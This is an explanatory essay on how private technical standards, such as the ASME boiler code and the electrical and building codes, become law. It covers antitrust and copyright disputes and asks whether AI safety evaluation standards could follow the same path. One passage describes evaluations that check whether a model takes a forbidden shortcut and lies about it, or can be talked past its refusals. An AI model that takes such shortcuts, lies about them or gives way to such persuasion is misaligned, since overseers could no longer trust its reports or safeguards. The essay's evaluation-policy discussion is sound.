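# Technical standards bodies as regulators: how private standards become law, and whether AI safety evaluation standards could

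## What a technical standard is and how a law can make it binding

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for repeated use. One standard might specify the pitch of a screw thread, and another the way a laboratory measures how fast a curtain burns. Standards bodies, the organisations that draft and publish these documents, are mostly private associations with no power to make law. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Lawmakers often make standards compulsory, usually by naming the document instead of writing out the requirements themselves. *Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* (Bremer, 2019) cites a government database showing that US federal regulations refer to private standards in more than 23,000 places. Lawmakers in several countries must now decide whether the same method would work for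 AI, with standards that set out how to test a model for danger.

The official international definition is a little narrower. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and Croatia's national standards body, HZN, reprints it. Under this definition, a document is a standard only if it was produced by consensus and approved by a recognised body. It can contain rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results".

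That last phrase covers two kinds of document. A process standard sets out what an organisation must do. A restaurant that follows a food hygiene standard writes down the temperature of its fridge twice a day, and an auditor reads the log without testing the food. A performance standard sets the result a product must reach in a test. To test a bicycle helmet, a laboratory straps it to a dummy head, drops both on an anvil and measures the shock to the head. The maker may build the helmet however it likes. People already confuse the two kinds of standard in AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard for managing a company's AI work. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a certificate under it does not show that any particular AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act.

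### Who writes standards

Most industrial countries have a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, which publishes national standards and votes on international ones on the country's behalf. The United States has a looser system, in which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write product standards but writes none itself. There were 234 of these organisations in 2025, according to ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025).

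A developer must follow ANSI's "essential requirements", which ANSI (2026) left unchanged this year, to keep its accreditation. Coglianese's *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* lists them: anyone with a material interest may take part, though perhaps for a fee; no single interest may dominate; and the developer must consider every written objection and offer an appeal. A standard adopted under rules like these is a consensus standard. The accreditation covers only procedure, so a developer can follow every rule and still publish a weak standard.

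Many of the accredited developers are private societies. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, wrote the boiler code that American states later made law. ASTM International has more than 12,000 standards, on subjects from consumer products to aviation. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) covers fire and electrical hazards, and some of its documents are "codes", meaning standards broad enough for a legislature to adopt whole. Governments are also involved in standards work. Staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission sit in on ASTM meetings, and a laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology has its own *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025). South Korea's main standards body is a government agency.

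Internationally, ISO sets standards for most subjects and IEC for electrical ones. ISO has more than 165 members, one national body per country, and ANSI represents the United States. Countries vote in ISO, while in ASTM the voters are committee members from industry, universities and government. In both, much of the expertise comes from the firms the standards will affect, and Coglianese worries that businesses may use their power over standards to benefit themselves at the public's expense.

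### How a standard gets written

The stages are much the same everywhere; the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, describes six that ISO, BSI and other bodies share. The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026) give the procedure in the most detail:

1. A national body, or one of a few other authorised proposers, suggests a project. The committee votes over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree (these are the national bodies that have signed up to work on the committee), and at least four or five of them must also supply experts. A "no" without a stated reason does not count.
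2. The experts write a working draft and keep at it until they agree.
3. The draft goes to the whole committee, normally for eight weeks of comments. The committee must respond to all of them, and new drafts follow until the chair finds a consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. All national bodies then vote on an "enquiry draft" over 12 weeks. This is the public's main chance to comment, because many national bodies publish the draft at home and collect views on it, but only the national body has a vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
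5. The committee answers the comments in writing. If the answers lead to technical changes, the new text normally goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. If they don't, it goes straight to publication.
6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard, which it owns and usually sells.
7. The committee reviews a first edition within five years. It can then confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes, or revise it sooner.

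At ASTM, a task group drafts a standard, a subcommittee votes on it, and then the main committee votes. Anyone who votes "no" must give a technical reason in writing, and the committee must either change the draft or find the objection unpersuasive.

ISO and IEC define "consensus" as general agreement, reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account, in which no important group among the "concerned interests" keeps up its opposition on a point of substance. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and a sustained objection is not a veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail, they may record it and carry on, leaving the objector to appeal. The leaders also decide which interests are "concerned", and these powers give the chair considerable influence.

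Coglianese suggests that standards bodies may move faster than some government agencies, and mentions AI as a field where that could help. The ISO/IEC timetable gives some reason to doubt this. At their default lengths, the votes and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not including drafting. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, unless it gets its single extension of up to a year. Time spent comparing test results between laboratories does not count towards the limit.

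A committee can also publish a document more quickly than a full standard. It can issue a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need. This requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a more permanent document. The committee can also issue a Technical Specification, by a two-thirds vote, for a subject "still under development". Both can contain requirements, so a lawmaker in a hurry could refer to either one, though it would have less agreement behind it than a full standard.

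### Seven ways to give a standard legal force

Standards bodies encourage governments to use their work. ISO's *Brand new tools for public policy* (2014) announced a brochure issued with IEC and a website, both meant to show policy makers how to refer to standards in regulations. A regulation can refer to a standard in several ways, and the wording determines who ends up in control.

Suppose a Ladder Institute publishes a standard called L7. The 2020 edition requires a ladder to hold 150 kilograms, and the 2026 edition raises this to 175. A company is selling a ladder that holds 160. What happens to the company depends on how the legislature worded the law. The example wordings below run roughly from most to least binding on the company.

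> No one may sell a ladder that does not meet L7, 2020 edition.

This is a static reference, so the ladder stays legal until the legislature amends the law, even if engineers agree that 150 kilograms is too low. Making an outside document part of a law by naming it is called incorporation by reference. Bremer explains that the text becomes binding even though the official law books never print it, so a reader may have to buy a copy to learn what the law requires.

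> No one may sell a ladder that does not meet the latest edition of L7.

Under a dynamic reference, the ladder becomes illegal on the day the new edition takes effect, without any decision by a public official. The entry *undated reference* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, defines such a reference as one under which later revisions apply without any change to the regulation. Technical progress then requires changes only to the standard. HZN's *References to standards in regulations* lists this among the advantages of references in general, but with a static reference somebody still has to amend the law.

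> The Ladder Institute shall write safety rules for ladder makers, and each rule binds them once the Ladder Commission approves it.

Here the institute is a permanent rule-writer under public supervision. The 160-kilogram ladder is legal until the commission, a government agency, approves the higher figure. How much this protects the public depends on whether the commission examines the rules or just signs them.

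> A ladder must be safe to climb. Inspectors shall presume that a ladder is safe if it meets the edition of L7 listed in the Official Gazette.

This is a presumption of conformity. Once the gazette lists the 2026 edition, the company may keep selling its ladder but must prove in some other way that it is safe. European product law uses this approach for "harmonised" standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) stresses that the legal effect comes from the official citation, not from the standard itself. Companies can have less choice in practice than the law suggests. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes research by Gornet and Maxwell which found that the presumption makes any other way of complying "more costly and time-consuming".

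> No one may sue a maker over the design of a ladder that met the current edition of L7 on the day of sale.

Under this safe harbour, the company can sell the weaker ladder without breaking any rule, but it loses its protection if somebody falls. Real safe harbours often protect less. Coglianese notes that Kentucky and Indiana presume a product was not defective if it conformed to the standards of its time, but an injured person can still overturn that presumption with evidence.

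> In a lawsuit over a ladder injury, the jury may consider whether the ladder met L7.

Washington State has a statute along these lines, and courts elsewhere have often done the same without one. The standard is then evidence of what a reasonably careful maker would have done, and it can help either side. Coglianese describes a 1989 case in which Nevada's supreme court upheld an instruction to presume an elevator's maker and owner negligent if the elevator had violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. In a 1981 case about a power saw, a federal appeals court let the manufacturer use a private standard as some evidence of its care. But Pennsylvania's courts kept an ASME standard for electric hoists from the jury because the claim did not depend on whether the maker had been careless. Because courts treat standards differently, a company can't know in advance how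 much conforming to one will help it in a lawsuit.

> Each country that regulates ladders shall base its rules on the international ladder standard, unless that standard would fail to protect its people.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status through a treaty duty on governments. The duty affects companies only through whatever national law follows. Of the seven ways a law can make a standard binding, this one therefore has the weakest direct effect on companies, though it can shape the national laws of many countries at once.

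### AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely, or how well its safeguards hold. To look for a dangerous capability, testers might see whether a model can break into a mock company network. To look for unsafe behaviour, they might set it an office task with a forbidden shortcut and watch whether it takes the shortcut and lies about it afterwards. To test the safeguards, they try to talk the model into giving help that it should refuse. In each case, somebody has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a problem. Two teams that choose differently can reach different verdicts on the same model, and people disagree about how far to rely on the results.

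Those choices are a large part of why governments want common evaluations. If each developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them) designs its own tests, a regulator has no good way to compare their safety reports. A law that forbids releasing a model above some level of danger also needs an agreed way to measure the danger. A test that several countries accept would save developers from repeating the work in each. Another reason is legal standing. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes assessing an emotion-recognition system with a structured catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and acknowledges that this did not amount to the assessment the EU's AI Act requires.

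Three questions show how much power a law hands over when it makes a standard binding, whether the standard covers ladders or frontier AI models. Who writes the standard, and do the firms that must follow it hold most of the votes? Who revises it, and does the law change automatically when they do? Who answers to the public if the standard proves too weak, or if people cannot read it without paying?

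## Boiler explosions and the ASME code

At 7:50 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. According to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), the blast tore through the four-storey building. The roof and floors fell on top of one another, and the wreckage burned with survivors trapped under timber and shoe machinery. ASME counts 58 dead and 117 injured, though it dates the explosion to 10 March. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory had just switched from its newer boiler, which needed maintenance after a hard winter, back to an old one.

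Boilers exploded often in the 1880s. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, gives one insurer's count of 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. *Steam*, a book of the period, gives 198 explosions for 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt, and adds that many more probably went unrecorded. Boiler pressures were also rising. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts a typical pressure at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890.

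The federal government was reluctant to write rules for industry, so insurers did most of the inspecting. The figures for 1880 came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began inspecting boilers in the 1860s, according to Design World. In January 1890, its journal, The Locomotive, published a tally of 8,746 defects, including overloaded safety valves and boilers with no pressure gauge. Hartford could refuse to insure a dangerous boiler, but it couldn't stop the owner from running it.

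Massachusetts made boiler safety compulsory in 1907. Its legislature created a Board of Boiler Rules, with a seat each for the state's chief inspector, boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. The board's rules covered how to build a boiler and how to calculate the pressure it could safely carry. Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911.

### One code for every state

Boiler makers sold across state lines. A boiler for Massachusetts had to carry the mark "Mass. Std." and one for Ohio "Ohio Std.", and other states and cities were considering their own rules. Each new set of rules could require new drawings and a slightly different boiler, so manufacturers had good reason to prefer one strict code to a dozen conflicting ones. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, appointed a committee to write a model code that any state could adopt. Its members included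 boiler makers, an insurance engineer and professors of engineering.

The committee circulated drafts and held hearings, and ASME published the result in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. Nobody had to follow it, so the manufacturers backed a campaign group, the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which lobbied states to write the code into law. States and cities did so over the following decades. By 1982, 46 states had adopted it, and ASME now puts the number at 49, along with every Canadian province. More than 800 volunteers maintain the code, which has grown to 28 books.

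A legislature could still reject or change the code. But a state that rewrote a paragraph would bring back the problem the manufacturers had wanted to solve, so states had a strong reason to accept whatever the committee wrote.

### What the code fixes

The code specifies which steels a maker may use, how thick the walls must be and how to join the plates. The safety valves must be able to release steam as fast as the boiler can make it. Before the boiler goes into service, the maker fills it with water and raises the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak shell will usually leak instead of exploding.

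The basic calculation of the working limit is short. Steam inside a cylinder pushes its two halves apart. For each inch of length, the force is the pressure times the diameter, and two thicknesses of wall have to hold it. The shell therefore bursts when the pressure reaches the strength of the steel times the wall thickness, divided by the radius. The first edition made two corrections to this. A riveted seam is weaker than solid plate, so the inspector multiplies by the seam's "efficiency", its strength as a fraction of the plate's. Then the inspector divides by a factor of safety, which was 5 for new boilers:

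> allowable pressure = (steel strength × wall thickness × seam efficiency) ÷ (radius × factor of safety)

A boiler five feet across has a radius of 30 inches. If its half-inch plates have a strength of 60,000 psi and its seam is 75% as strong as the plate, it should burst at 60,000 × 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 30, or 750 psi. Dividing by 5 gives an allowable pressure of 150 psi, and the water test is at 225 psi.

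An inspector could read the strength of the steel from the mill's stamp on the plate, measure the thickness and diameter, and work out the efficiency from the pattern of rivets. Two inspectors working independently would both get 150. No one can yet count on that kind of agreement between two teams testing an AI model. The factor of safety reflects the committee's judgement of how much extra steel is worth paying for, and can't be measured on the boiler. As materials and methods improved, later committees lowered it in stages to 3.5 for most boilers.

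The calculation also assumes that the steel is sound. Many old boilers had lap seams, where one plate overlaps the next, and cracks could grow there out of sight. Farm Collector, a magazine for people who restore old machinery, warns that tapping the seam with a hammer will not find these cracks, and it attributes a prohibition in the ASME code to their slow growth. The first edition already barred lap seams along the length of larger shells, so an inspector could reject the boiler without finding a crack.

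Several parties enforce the code. ASME accredits the manufacturer. An authorised inspector, who works for an insurer or a government rather than the manufacturer, checks the calculations, watches the pressure test and signs a report. The manufacturer may stamp the boiler with ASME's mark only after the inspector has signed. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, founded by chief inspectors in 1919, commissions these inspectors, so officials in one state can trust an inspection done in another. Most states also require inspections once the boiler is in use.

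### How much safer the code made boilers

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding", but its history gives no accident counts to support this. Boiler explosions are certainly much rarer than they were in the 1880s, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the code.

Insurers had been inspecting boilers for about fifty years before the code's first edition. *Steam* reports that the yearly toll had stayed roughly level for a decade while boilers were spreading quickly, so the risk per boiler may already have been falling. After 1915, many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and welding replaced rivets. A fair test of the code's effect would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted it early and late. However, the old counts are unreliable. *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives more than 2,000 explosions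 for the 1880s, ASME's first decade, while the yearly average in *Steam* would give a lower total over ten years.

There is a better case for the narrower claim that the code gave inspectors in nearly every state the same legal grounds for rejecting a dangerous boiler, something insurers alone could not have done.

### The nuclear regulator's conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same code for reactors but keeps more control over it. Its rule, 10 CFR 50.55a (*Codes and standards*), lists each approved edition of the code's rules for building reactor components, from 1963 to 2021. This is a static reference, so a new edition has no legal effect until the NRC adds it to the list. The rule also sets many conditions, some of which forbid plant owners to use particular paragraphs of the code.

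ASME publishes a new edition of its code every two years, and the law lags behind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024. Its *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026), published in February, proposed adopting the next edition, but in July the 2021 edition was still the newest on the list of adopted editions.

The NRC uses the time to review the text. Its engineers sit on the ASME committees and argue over drafts. They then go through the changes with colleagues at the agency, whose managers approve a position on each change. If the engineers lose an important argument in committee, the NRC can still add a condition to the regulation.

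In the 2023 edition of its code, ASME removed several limits on mechanical clamps, which plant owners can fit to damaged pipes. One was a ban on clamps for pipes larger than six inches, which ASME dropped because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had once approved such a clamp. The NRC answered that this clamp was on a discharge line that did not affect the system's ability to remove heat, and that approving it for one pipe did not justify clamps on any number of others. The agency proposed to keep the ban.

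ASME sometimes persuades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well. The NRC had required some of the people who test metal for hidden flaws to renew their certificates every three years, although the code allowed five. In 2024 ASME sent the agency a letter arguing that hands-on practice kept these testers' skills up, and the NRC now proposes to accept five years. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has also petitioned the NRC to remove some conditions on using the code that the institute considers unnecessary for safety.

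The NRC must justify every part of the ASME code that it declines to adopt, which requires engineers who know the subject as well as the ASME committee does. Few state boiler offices could match the NRC's expertise.

### ASME v. Hydrolevel

Adopting a dated edition of the code, with conditions, does not settle what an unclear sentence in it means. In 1971 two members of an ASME subcommittee used such ambiguity against a small company. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

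A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel first. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades with a float-based design. In the mid-1960s a rival, Hydrolevel, began selling a fixed probe. Boiling water surges and can momentarily leave a probe dry even when the boiler has plenty of water, so Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. The code required the cutoff to act when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. A probe mounted high enough could meet that requirement even with the delay.

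Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. M&M's vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford insurance company. They agreed to send ASME a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped word the letter so that the answer would be no, and another M&M vice president signed it.

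ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as they routinely did with such questions. The committee's procedures allowed him to answer without consulting anyone if he treated the reply as "unofficial". He wrote that a delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply on the society's letterhead without checking it. M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

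Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later, from a former customer, and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not prohibit time delays, but its reply also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. When the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone involved without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

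M&M settled for $725,000 and the Hartford company for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court entered a judgment of more than $7 million under antitrust law, which triples damages. An appeals court upheld ASME's liability but found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation. The Supreme Court ruled only on liability, siding with Hydrolevel 6–3.

Five justices held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who appear to act with its authority, even if it neither approved of the conduct nor gained from it. They reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its committees. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result only because the jury had found that ASME adopted the conduct as its own. Justice Powell, writing for the three dissenters, noted that ASME received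 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code. He argued that one fraudulent answer had exposed a nonprofit society to ruinous damages, and that it might now stop answering. But ASME had already begun to publish the questions and its replies, and the extra scrutiny revealed some replies that needed correcting.

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) uses the case as a lesson for committee members. Its *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that people with a commercial interest may properly help write standards if the committee is balanced and they disclose their interests. M&M valued James's committee seats for commercial reasons. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping him on, citing his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies to 'legislate' in favor" of the company's products.

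The wording of the code never changed during the affair. ASME applied its consensus rules to the text of the code but let one chairman answer questions about it, so Hardin's letter went out without a vote. A year later, with James as its chairman, the subcommittee voted to confirm the intent of the letter's first paragraph. Changing a standard openly can take far more people, as when steel companies packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with voters. A lawmaker who controls the text of a standard may therefore still leave the standards body the power to interpret it. The NRC has taken back some of that power. Interpretations elsewhere in the ASME code could have allowed clamps on a reactor's most critical pipes, so the agency proposes to state in the regulation that the clamp rules do not apply to those pipes.

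## Electrical and building codes: who votes, and who may read the law

American cities usually enact the National Electrical Code instead of writing their own rules for wiring houses. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organisation, revises the code every three years. For the rest of the building, most cities use the International Building Code, which belongs to another private organisation, the International Code Council. Both are model codes, like ASME's boiler code.

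### How a model code becomes local law

Some states adopt one edition for the whole state, often through a board that holds a hearing first. Others leave the choice to cities and counties, so neighboring cities can enforce different editions. The law usually names a specific edition, so many places enforce text that the code's owner has already replaced.

States and cities also amend the text. Chicago makes builders run most house wiring through metal pipe, though the National Electrical Code allows a cheaper plastic-sheathed cable. In 2009 the International Code Council's model code for houses began requiring sprinklers in new homes. Home builders campaigned against the requirement, and most states removed it. So elected officials overrule a standards body when a rule is expensive enough for an organised group to complain. Most of a code never meets such opposition, and the Supreme Court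 observed in 1988 that many governments enacted the electrical code "with little or no change".

A person who wants to know what the law requires may need several documents. Philadelphia adopted the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, which refers to outside standards, including ten from ASTM on steel and aluminium. A builder therefore needs the city's own amendments, the building code from one private owner and the metal standards from another.

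### The steel makers' votes

In 1980 almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, was steel. Indian Head, a company that had just begun selling plastic (PVC) conduit, proposed that the 1981 edition of the electrical code allow it. Indian Head claimed that plastic bent more easily, cost less to install and was less likely to cause a short circuit. But there was a scientific basis for worrying that PVC would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The U.S. Supreme Court described the dispute that followed in its 1988 decision, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*

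One of NFPA's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people. Allied brought 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on its recruits' fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition.

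The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164. NFPA had tens of thousands of members, but fewer than 800 votes decided what many American cities would enact. Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board, which rejected the appeal because the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury accepted that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process, and it set Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, before tripling.

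Allied's defence relied on a 1961 case, *Noerr*, in which railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Under that decision, companies that lobby the government together are generally immune from antitrust law, even if their publicity is deceptive. Allied argued that packing the NFPA meeting was lobbying too, because so many governments routinely enacted whatever the meeting approved. The trial judge agreed that NFPA was "akin to a legislature" and threw out the verdict. An appeals court restored it, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, 7–2.

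Justice Brennan's majority opinion rejected the comparison between NFPA and a legislature, because no government had given NFPA official authority and many of the people voting had money at stake and did not answer to the public. Brennan added that when competitors agree on a product standard, they are in effect agreeing not to trade in some products. Antitrust law tolerates such agreements only if the process is fair. Allied had organised the votes that made the decision, which went beyond trying to persuade NFPA. It could not defend itself by saying it had followed NFPA's rules, because an association can't excuse its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting weak rules. Allied remained free to lobby governments directly, or to bring NFPA evidence about toxic fumes.

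The majority admitted the case was "close to the line". Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the claim to immunity was even stronger than in *Noerr* and objected that people who help write codes would now face antitrust suits.

The damages also covered only part of the harm: sales lost through the code's own influence on the market, for example when buyers avoided plastic conduit in places where it was legal. Indian Head recovered nothing for sales it lost because governments had enacted the 1981 code, although Allied itself argued that most of the anticompetitive effect came from those enactments. NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. But a city that had enacted the 1981 edition unchanged would have continued to exclude it until the city adopted a later edition or amended its law.

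Six years earlier, in the Hydrolevel case, the Court had held ASME liable for the acts of its committee members. Together, the two decisions give standards bodies and the firms on their committees a reason not to abuse the process. But an antitrust suit needs a competitor who has lost money. If firms had packed the meeting to defeat a costly safety rule, the victims might have been people in future fires, who would have had much more trouble suing. NFPA now requires people to have been members for at least 180 days before they can vote at such a meeting, which makes last-minute recruitment harder, but firms can still pack a meeting by recruiting earlier.

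### Who owns the text

American courts have long held that nobody can copyright a statute or a judge's opinion. A model code enacted into law is a harder case because a private body wrote it.

In the 1990s Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, wanted to post local building codes. He had trouble finding copies in the towns, so he paid $72 for the model code that two of them, Anna and Savoy, had enacted, and put it online. The code's author, the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), objected. In *Veeck v. SBCCI* (2002), the full federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck nine to six.

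The majority reasoned that the public is the author of its laws, whoever drafts them, and that everyone must be free to read and copy them. It added that copyright protects the way something is expressed, but not facts. Once Anna had enacted the code, the text was a fact about Anna's law, and the only accurate way to state it was to quote it. SBCCI kept its copyright in the model code, but anyone could copy the text as the law of Anna. The majority doubted that this would stop anyone writing codes, since trade organisations want uniform rules for their own reasons.

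The *Veeck* majority limited its ruling by distinguishing SBCCI, which wrote codes so that towns would enact them, from authors who wrote something for another purpose that a law later cited. ASTM's metal standards look more like the second kind of work, because engineers would use them even if no law mentioned them.

The Supreme Court addressed a closely related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal texts, had posted Georgia's official code along with its annotations, which summarise court rulings and other material. A private publisher had drafted the annotations for a state commission. The Court held, 5–4, that Georgia could not claim copyright in them, because the commission was an arm of the legislature and copyright law does not treat lawmakers as authors of what they produce in their official work. Chief Justice Roberts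 pointed out that people who read only the free version of the code would not learn that courts had struck down some of its laws.

This rule depends on who wrote the text, not on whether the text binds anyone. LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely* (2026) explains that the rule does not directly settle the position of ASTM, a private organisation. The rule may even weaken *Veeck*, since a private committee has no official power to make law.

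Public.Resource.Org had also posted many standards belonging to ASTM, NFPA and a third body, and all three sued. A trial judge ruled for them, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that ruling in 2018. Its opinion, which Schwimmer Legal's *Text of ASTM v Public Resource DC Circ decision re fair use* (2018) reproduces, left "for another day" whether a standard keeps its copyright after a law incorporates it. The judges considered fair use instead, a defence that excuses some copying of copyrighted works. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market.

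When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 2023, the court held that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use (IP Update, *Standard Practice*, 2023). The nonprofit posted the standards to tell people what the law was, a different purpose from ASTM's, which was to tell industry about good practice. The judges also noted that ASTM's sales had grown over the 15 years the nonprofit had been posting standards.

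Under the reasoning in *Veeck*, anyone may copy the enacted text. Fair use protects only one copier at a time, so the standards bodies, which kept their copyrights, could still sue the next website, and it would have to defend its own copying.

### UpCodes

UpCodes, a company founded in 2016, runs a searchable library of building codes. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* says the site arranges the codes by jurisdiction and adds local amendments, so users can see in one place what the local law requires. Anyone with a free account can read the codes, and subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks, notes and AI tools. In April 2024 UpCodes posted the ten ASTM standards that apply in Philadelphia through the International Building Code. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued.

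The trial judge refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Philadelphia, upheld the refusal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the appeals judges thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. The company's profit motive did little to help either side, because customers paid for its tools and could read the standards for free. The judges considered it reasonable to copy whole standards because the building code had incorporated them whole. It was also reasonable to copy notes and appendices that aren't binding, because they help readers understand the parts that are.

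Market harm was the closest question. The free copies could replace ASTM's paid ones, and ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling standards. But UpCodes showed only the editions adopted into law, and ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards. The court had no figure for how much ASTM earns from standards incorporated into law. It called the market harm factor "equivocal" and warned that large losses might stop ASTM from developing new standards, which would also hurt the public.

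The decision is only a forecast of who will win. UpCodes may keep the standards online while the trial court gathers evidence, including how many subscribers ASTM has lost since 2024.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of the copying. The objection has some force, because a builder may open either edition to decide what steel to buy. But Philadelphia's law requires builders to follow the old edition, and ASTM's customers often need the new one.

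The law's static reference protects ASTM's sales by leaving a gap between the legal edition and the latest one. If Philadelphia's law always pointed to the newest edition, the free copy would be the one that engineers now pay for. Free access would therefore cost the standards body more under dynamic references.

### Who pays for the drafting

Much of the academic case against charging people to read binding law comes from two law professors, Nina Mendelson and Peter Strauss. A construction firm can treat the price of a standard as a business expense, but Mendelson has stressed the position of everyone else the law affects. A tenant who wants to know if a building's wiring is legal, for example, would have to pay personally, and people can't judge whether officials chose a good rule if they can't read it. Strauss has objected that when a law makes a standard compulsory, the standard's owner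 can charge buyers who have no alternative. He has suggested that governments print the requirement itself in the official text and treat private standards as one acceptable way of meeting it.

Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2025* (2025), a bill usually called the Pro Codes Act, makes their case in its opening findings, which state that governments get standards without cost to taxpayers because the bodies fund the process from sales and licences. Bremer has argued that free access would shift the cost elsewhere. An agency might have to pay for a licence or write its own rules at public expense. A standards body could also charge the people who take part in drafting, but that would favour the firms with the most money.

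It is hard to estimate how much revenue standards bodies would lose from free access. ASTM's 70% is an upper limit on the share of its revenue at risk, because it includes standards that no law mentions and new editions that no law has adopted yet. Public.Resource.Org's 15 years of posting standards suggest the true loss is much smaller, at least for ASTM. But a well-designed commercial site could take more customers than a nonprofit's archive of scanned documents.

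As a compromise, many standards bodies already let anyone read standards incorporated into law on a website, but not print or download them. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit complained that the text on such sites was not searchable and blurred when enlarged, and that readers who zoomed in often had to scroll sideways to finish a line. Better software could fix most of these problems, but it would not let a company like UpCodes combine a standard with local amendments, and builders and tenants need that combined text.

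### The Pro Codes bill

The Pro Codes Act would write the compromise into copyright law. A standards body would keep its copyright in an incorporated standard if it displayed the incorporated text online for free, with a searchable table of contents and index or something equivalent. The body could make readers open an account, but it could not use their personal details without consent. The bill would not require it to allow printing or downloading. Anyone claiming that the body had failed to meet these conditions would have to prove it.

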